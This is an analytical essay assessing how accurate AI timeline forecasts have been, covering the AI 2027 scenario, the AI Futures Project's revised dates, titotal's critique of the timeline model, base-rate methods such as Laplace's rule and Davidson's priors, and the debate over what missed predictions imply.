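| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
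| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | Anthropic had reached $47 billion by May |
| Leading company's value, 2026 | $2.5 trillion | Anthropic hoped for $1.4 trillion in November |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About three working weeks | Best public models had a 50% horizon of about one week in November |

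Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace when they gave each kind of measure equal weight. When they counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They preferred the lower estimate.

Early in 2026 the scenario did worst on how much AI speeds up research, scoring only 17% on this measure. In an exchange at Second Thoughts, a newsletter, a member of the group said the score was low mostly because the forecasters had revised their starting point, having decided that AI helped less in early 2025 than they had thought. Nine months later, in November, METR's estimate put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, making this measure the scenario's most striking success. No one had been able to observe the speed-up directly.

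Lifland and colleagues also listed clear failures in August. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a top priority in mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. The leading American company in the scenario is secure against top criminal hackers, but in reality Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure even against AI agents. But the best Chinese models were about four months behind on one index, close to the six months in the scenario.

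*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside scorecard from April, follows 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario. It lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of all the predictions, or 87% if the "emerging" and untestable ones are excluded. Neither figure is a good estimate of the scenario's accuracy, because the hard part, a runaway predicted for 2027, can't be checked yet.

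### Titotal's critique of the timeline model

A forecast can prove accurate even if the reasoning behind it is poor. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which examined the calculations behind the scenario's dates. Titotal was not defending a different date, and mainly argued that the model made a guess look like rigorous research.

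The main target was a curve to which Lifland and Jurkovic each gave about 40% of their weight. It starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Titotal worked out the formula, which the model's write-up had not included. With t in months, it is:

time horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t / 45)^(−6.6)

At 45 months the bracket is zero, so the horizon becomes infinite whatever its starting length. If the horizon had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, 60 billion times shorter, AI would reach a horizon of one and a half working months only about 15 months later on this curve. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be more than 13 years.

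Titotal conceded that the formula might still work as an approximation over a short period. But nobody had given a good reason for the figure of 10%, and the model included no uncertainty about it. Titotal also fitted two curves that matched METR's data about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

Other problems were more clearly mistakes. When titotal ran the model backward, it implied that AI research in 2025 was moving 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself thought AI had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3 to 30%. In the write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but their simulations used dates they had chosen by judgment. Members of the group had also shared a graph as their forecast, but the model had not produced it.

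Lifland checked the critique before publication, agreed with parts of it and promised corrections. The faulty graph also affected the later grading, because it made the forecast look more aggressive than it was. METR's 80% horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the actual model that matched the scenario.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but objects that titotal expects too close a match between every calculation and past data. That objection is fair for a rough model of something that has never happened, but it doesn't justify the choice of curve, which had a large effect on the forecast date. The forecasters replaced the model in December 2025.

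### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

Over 2025 the group's forecasts moved later. In 2026 they moved earlier three times. These are the median dates for an Automated Coder:

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November both said that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would likely arrive in 2027. Lifland had changed his forecast by more than two years in under three months.

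The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the move in April. METR had published a new version of its measurements, and the newest models had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that last change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

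The move in November followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used that report to derive a 1.7-fold speed-up, which had a probability of less than 4% in their most aggressive model.

The revisions can be read as honest forecasting. The forecasters published their numbers in advance, publicly admitted when they were wrong, and moved their dates both earlier and later. A forecaster who uses evidence well can't know which way the next revision will go, because anything foreseeable should already be in the forecast. Keeping the old dates after a result that had seemed so unlikely would have been stubborn.

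The other reading is that the forecasts are unstable. In August, Lifland was glad he had rejected the old model's date for a superhuman coder, December 2028, in favor of 2030, which he thought looked more accurate. Three months later, December 2028 looked better. If one report can move a forecast this far, the earlier ranges were too narrow, and the new ones may be too.

A rough test of whether forecasters change their minds too much is to add up the squared changes in their probabilities. For a well-calibrated forecaster who starts at a probability p, the squared changes up to the final outcome add up on average to p × (1 − p). Kokotajlo's published medians roughly fit a probability of AGI before 2029 that went from 55% in April 2025 to 35% in January 2026 and 75% in November, though these percentages are guesses. The squared changes come to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, compared with an average total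 of about 0.25 for a forecaster who starts at 55%.

The probability still has to move to 0 or 100%, so the total will probably finish above average, but one question is far too few to show that anyone overreacted. A bigger reason to doubt the new dates is that the group hasn't explained why its model missed. The estimate that prompted the new dates is also uncertain, and a value at the bottom of METR's range would have been much less surprising.

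### Errors about AI and errors about society

Forecasters have usually predicted AI's abilities more accurately than how people would use it. In the survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and within 13 points on two others. On the fifth, a cybersecurity test, the forecasters expected AI to score 62%, and it scored 82%. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

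The same people expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Many of them assumed revenue would at most triple in a year, but even from the correct starting figure, that would have produced $19 billion, well below the actual $30 billion.

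Forecasters have erred in both directions about society, expecting too little spending on AI and too much public worry. The biggest error in *AI 2027* was also about public attention, although its authors now suspect that they chose a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it did a year ago. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly with chatbots by 2026, and the real number is higher.

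Forecasts about factories and equipment have more often been too optimistic. Kokotajlo was too optimistic about chip plants, and participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

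When Collier suggested that people with early AI dates underestimate how long physical work takes, Kokotajlo called this a myth. He pointed out that he had not predicted widespread robots or self-driving cars for 2026. One missed forecast about chip factories is weak evidence against him, but the tournament shows that the mistake is common among forecasters.

Some forecasts were wrong about competition and politics. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027 and expected open-source models to fade. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) treats the AGI prediction as unresolved and the open-source prediction as the clearest miss.

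Kokotajlo's forecast about propaganda may be the hardest to grade. He had imagined Americans splitting by ideology into separate internets, each with its own AI, and that did not happen. But he told Collier that the effect of AI propaganda could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he had feared, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

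## What a record of missed dates can show

The dates that Simon, Good and others gave for human-level AI passed without it, and critics often conclude that 2027 will pass the same way. Written out, their argument has three lines:

1. Earlier forecasts that human-level AI was near turned out wrong.
2. Today's forecasts rest on the same kind of evidence.
3. So today's forecasts will probably turn out wrong too.

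Critics usually leave out line 2, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and so has a stake in the matter, complained on Astral Codex Ten that people try to rebut warnings about AI by citing an old scare that came to nothing, such as one about coffee. Anyone can answer with dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco or leaded gasoline. He admits that his own side does something similar when it cites Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to create one. An example picked to suit an argument shows only that such cases exist. Old AI forecasts are better evidence than the coffee scare because they are about AI, but an argument based on them still needs line 2.

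Line 2 is partly true. Simon had a few working programs, and Good based his reasoning on the brain of a small lizard. METR roughly measured how fast AI was improving inside a company that builds it, so the evidence that AI will soon do most AI research is of a new kind. But nobody has data on whether AI will master everything else soon afterwards, so forecasters rely on judgment for that step, as Simon did.

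Vinge is an awkward precedent for today's forecasters because he also had a measured trend, in computer hardware, but no good way to tell how much hardware would be enough. People who extend METR's time-horizon graph face the same problem, since they have to guess how long a horizon automated research requires.

### How much a forecast should move anyone

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the tipping point is near, then learns one more fact. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

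| What they learn | How often this happens if the event is near | How often if it is not | Their 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident forecasters say it is near | 95% | 70% | 13% |
| A measured indicator points to it | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| No confident forecaster says it is near | 5% | 30% | 2% |

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Confident forecasts are 95/70, or about 1.36, times as common when the event is near as when it is not, so they raise the odds to 1.36 to 9, which is a 13% chance. The indicator is four times as common when the event is near, so it raises the original odds to 4 to 9, which is a 31% chance.

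The record of missed dates is evidence about the 70% in the first row. People have announced that AI was near in decades when it wasn't, so one more announcement does little to raise the estimate. It would push the estimate below 10% only if confident forecasts were rarer when the event is near than when it is not, and nothing in the record suggests that.

A poor record is therefore a reason to discount the forecaster, but not the indicator's 80% and 20%, unless the forecaster also chose the indicator or guessed the numbers that went into it. Several of the AI Futures Project's methods rely on its own guesses.

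### Why early warnings fail

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it without harm. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Warnings of any unprecedented event follow this pattern, because they all fail until one comes true.

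Forecasters should lose more trust over a failed prediction if they gave it a high probability. Alexander compares a theory that each new provocation has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war with a theory that the chance is zero. If each theory starts with a 50% probability of being right, three provocations without a war lower the first theory's probability only to 48.5%. A forecaster who had given a 90% chance of war each time would have almost no credibility left.

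The same arithmetic applies to the November forecasts. Suppose a reader trusts a forecaster and a doubter equally, and the doubter sees a 5% chance that AI that dominates top experts will arrive before 2028.

| Chance the forecaster gave | Trust in the forecaster if it doesn't arrive | Trust if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 80% |
| 35% | 41% | 88% |
| 65% | 27% | 93% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

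The 20% figure for the end of 2027 comes from Valentine (2026), in *Cold Takes*. Valentine denies that a miss would "discredit" the AI research community, any more than a post offering a bet against short timelines discredited the sceptics who wrote it. That is right for a forecaster at 20%. The AI Futures Project's estimates range from 35 to 65%, so a miss would considerably damage the credibility of its more confident members.

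Alexander limits his defense to events that must happen eventually and become more likely with time, such as an old man's death. It doesn't cover someone who predicts a dictatorship at every election, because one may never come. Most people on both sides think AI will surpass human experts at some point, so repeated early warnings of that are forgivable. But an intelligence explosion will never happen if the returns to research are too low, so each year of fast progress without one should count against the prediction that it will.

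A reader of the essay asked when someone who believes a thing is inevitable should give up that belief. Another Astral Codex Ten reader worked out an example in which someone is 99% sure an event will happen and thinks it equally likely on each of the next 1,000 days. The first day without the event should barely change that person's confidence, but after 990 such days it should fall to about 50%.

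Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) had already studied this kind of problem in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. They imagined looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
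| 7 | 33% | 33% |

As each drawer turns up empty, the chance of finding the item at all falls, but the chance of finding it in the next drawer rises. A commenter on *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011) applied this to AI. Someone who was 90% sure in 2000 that AI would arrive by 2100, with every year equally likely, should still have been 88.9% sure after 11 years without it. By the end of 2026, the figure would be about 87%, and the chance of AI arriving in the following year would have risen from 0.9% to 1.2%. For someone with this starting view, a quarter-century without AI is only weak evidence against its arrival by 2100.

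### Seventy years without success

The desk has a known number of drawers, but nobody knows how many years AI research needs. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for cases where we know only how often something has happened so far. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is:

1 / (n + 2)

AI research began in 1956. After about 70 years without human-level AI, the estimated chance of achieving it in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%, and the chance over the next ten years is 12%. Unlike in the desk example, each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next try will succeed.

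Laplace's rule would have given implausibly high chances of AI in 1956, as *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) points out. Anyone using it then would have given AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. The rule doesn't account for how rarely ambitious research projects succeed in their first year.

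Davidson's version lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, the chance after *n* failed years is, in the simplest case:

1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. Davidson prefers values of N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as the central estimate, which amounts to expecting in 1956 that AGI had even odds of arriving within about three centuries. (His AGI does virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money.) He drew on several comparisons, including 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields eventually built, in a median of 75 years, and calls all these arguments fairly weak. Brought up to 2026, his formula gives these chances for the next year:

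| First-year chance | Clock starts in 1956 | Clock starts in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 0.79% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 0.31% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.10% |

The later start date reflects the view that serious attempts began only when researchers could afford roughly as much computing power as a brain uses. Choosing it changes the forecast a lot under Laplace's rule, but hardly at all if the assumed chance of success in the first year is low.

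If the yearly chance of developing AGI starts at 1 in 300, or 0.33%, seventy years of failure lower it only to 0.27%. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely soon therefore can't get that view from the failures. According to Davidson, they must have expected, before anyone started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The growth of research effort affects the forecast more than the starting date does. Counting by calendar year gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. If the total amount of research ever done doubles every five years, for example, the next five years will contain as much research as all of history up to now. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work, and 15% when he counted the computing power used to develop AI. Assuming a higher first-year chance and a start in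 2000 raised these to 12%, 25% and 28%. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's report, called the method useless because there is no clear-cut first try at AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. That is too harsh, but the chance assigned to the first year does largely determine the answer, and Davidson says it is the hardest input to pin down. He also left out all evidence about how close AI is. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term figures too high, because the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI, but it may well make them too low now.

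The base rate is still a useful starting point. To reach even odds, a person who starts with a 1.4% chance of AGI next year needs evidence that is about 70 times as likely if AGI is coming then as if it isn't. A person who starts at 0.27% needs evidence that is nearly 370 times as likely. No forecaster's opinion is evidence that strong, but several strong and independent indicators together might be.

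### Complaints about the forecasters

Critics often attack the forecasters themselves. Their most obvious complaint is that AI companies raise more money when people think their products will soon transform the world. But Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. Assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have worked fairly well. Superforecasters, who have no AI to sell, did worse. Williams adds that the comparison with Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company was a fraud, fails because AI verifiably works, and that many people outside the companies share the companies' view. However, Todd's correction is reliable only for the kinds of forecasts he tested, and it doesn't show how to correct a predicted date for superintelligence.

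The charge that the forecasters all know each other is harder to answer, since most of the dated forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from three groups. Ten forecasters like the one in the first illustration would together raise a 10% estimate to 70% if they reached their views independently, but only to 13% if nine of them copied the tenth. An Astral Codex Ten reader suggested watching how many people make the prediction, since a prediction made by one person, then two, then ten means more than one repeated three times by the same person. That helps only if the newcomers looked at the evidence themselves, and many of the people who moved their dates in November were reacting to the same METR report.

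The writer Freddie deBoer makes a psychological version of this complaint. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, he suggests that people like Musk, Kurzweil and Alexander may need to believe their times are important because they think they are important themselves. Alexander says he is wrong. If deBoer is right, it helps explain why people so often announce that AI is near when it isn't, but the first row of the table already includes a discount for those mistaken announcements. In his essay on coffee, Alexander also points out that anyone can allege the opposite bias, a habit of ignoring frightening or expensive problems, and that it is hard to show which bias is stronger.

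Another complaint is that a forecast of a vaguely defined milestone can't be shown to have missed. One writer in the discussion of *Broad timelines* likens AGI to a cloud, a concept that is useful despite its vagueness but much less so close up. The forecasters have a good reply, because they have written tests for their milestones, and Redwood Research published one for Anthropic's "powerful AI". But the AI Futures Project has replaced one coding milestone with another. The change may have been an improvement, but readers still have reason to ask for a forecast of the old milestone alongside the new one.

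Tadepalli makes the newest complaint, that people update their forecasts in a "suspiciously asymmetric" way. When METR's report on Anthropic came out, people posted that it made them feel physically ill. If everyone moves their dates earlier after dramatic news, but nobody moves them later after Google DeepMind's return or OpenAI's survey of its researchers, the dates will drift earlier regardless of how fast AI is progressing.

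A run of revisions in one direction isn't proof of this. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way one time in four. Redwood Research describes a forecaster who was surprised by Opus 4.5 and then, in the same direction, by Opus 4.6. This was probably because his old forecast had AI progressing too slowly.

Tadepalli's complaint relies on the principle that forecasters shouldn't be able to foresee their next revision, but a commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* showed how easily this principle misleads. Someone travelling down a river that ends in a waterfall should grow slightly less worried with every quiet mile, even though this moves their beliefs further from the truth. A good forecaster of a sudden event makes many small revisions toward later dates and an occasional large one toward earlier dates. The test is therefore whether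 forecasters move their dates later in quiet periods.

The AI Futures Project did so in 2025, when progress felt slower than *AI 2027* had predicted, as sorenj recalls in *sorenj's shortform*. In April 2026 it said it tentatively planned to revise its dates every quarter, which would make it consider dull months as well as exciting ones. But the November revision came out within days of METR's report, so the schedule doesn't fully answer Tadepalli. A revision toward later dates after a disappointing quarter in 2027 would be a better answer.

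### Doubters and their limits

Doubters have also been wrong. As machines passed the limits that Dreyfus had set, other critics named new ones. Suppose doubters announce a limit 95% of the time when AI is about to stall and 70% of the time when it isn't. Such an announcement then justifies the same small change in a reader's estimate as a confident forecast in the first table. The doubters' past errors don't show that AI has no limits, either. If AI can't learn some task, people who guess at it one task at a time will be wrong until they name the right one.

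That excuse applies to a critic who says AI can't do something *yet*, and who may be as reasonable as the doctor with the drug, but not to one who says a machine could never do it. The critics' phrase "hitting a wall" is at least as vague as the forecasters' "powerful AI". Critics can also have a reputation or an audience that depends on their doubts, and they talk to each other as much as forecasters do.

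In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls saying that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away for all he knew, and repeating it when challenged. He had not called it impossible or given a date, but he still counts the statement as an error because he thinks he should have taken more seriously the chance of civilization-altering AI within a decade. By that standard, very wide uncertainty can be a mistake, even though no event could strictly refute it.

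Few doubters give dates, which makes them look better than they may deserve. Lunt is an exception. He thinks *AI 2027* is way off and had imagined gloating about being right at Christmas 2027. He published *My AI Predictions for 2027* because he realized that this wouldn't count unless he had made his predictions public first.
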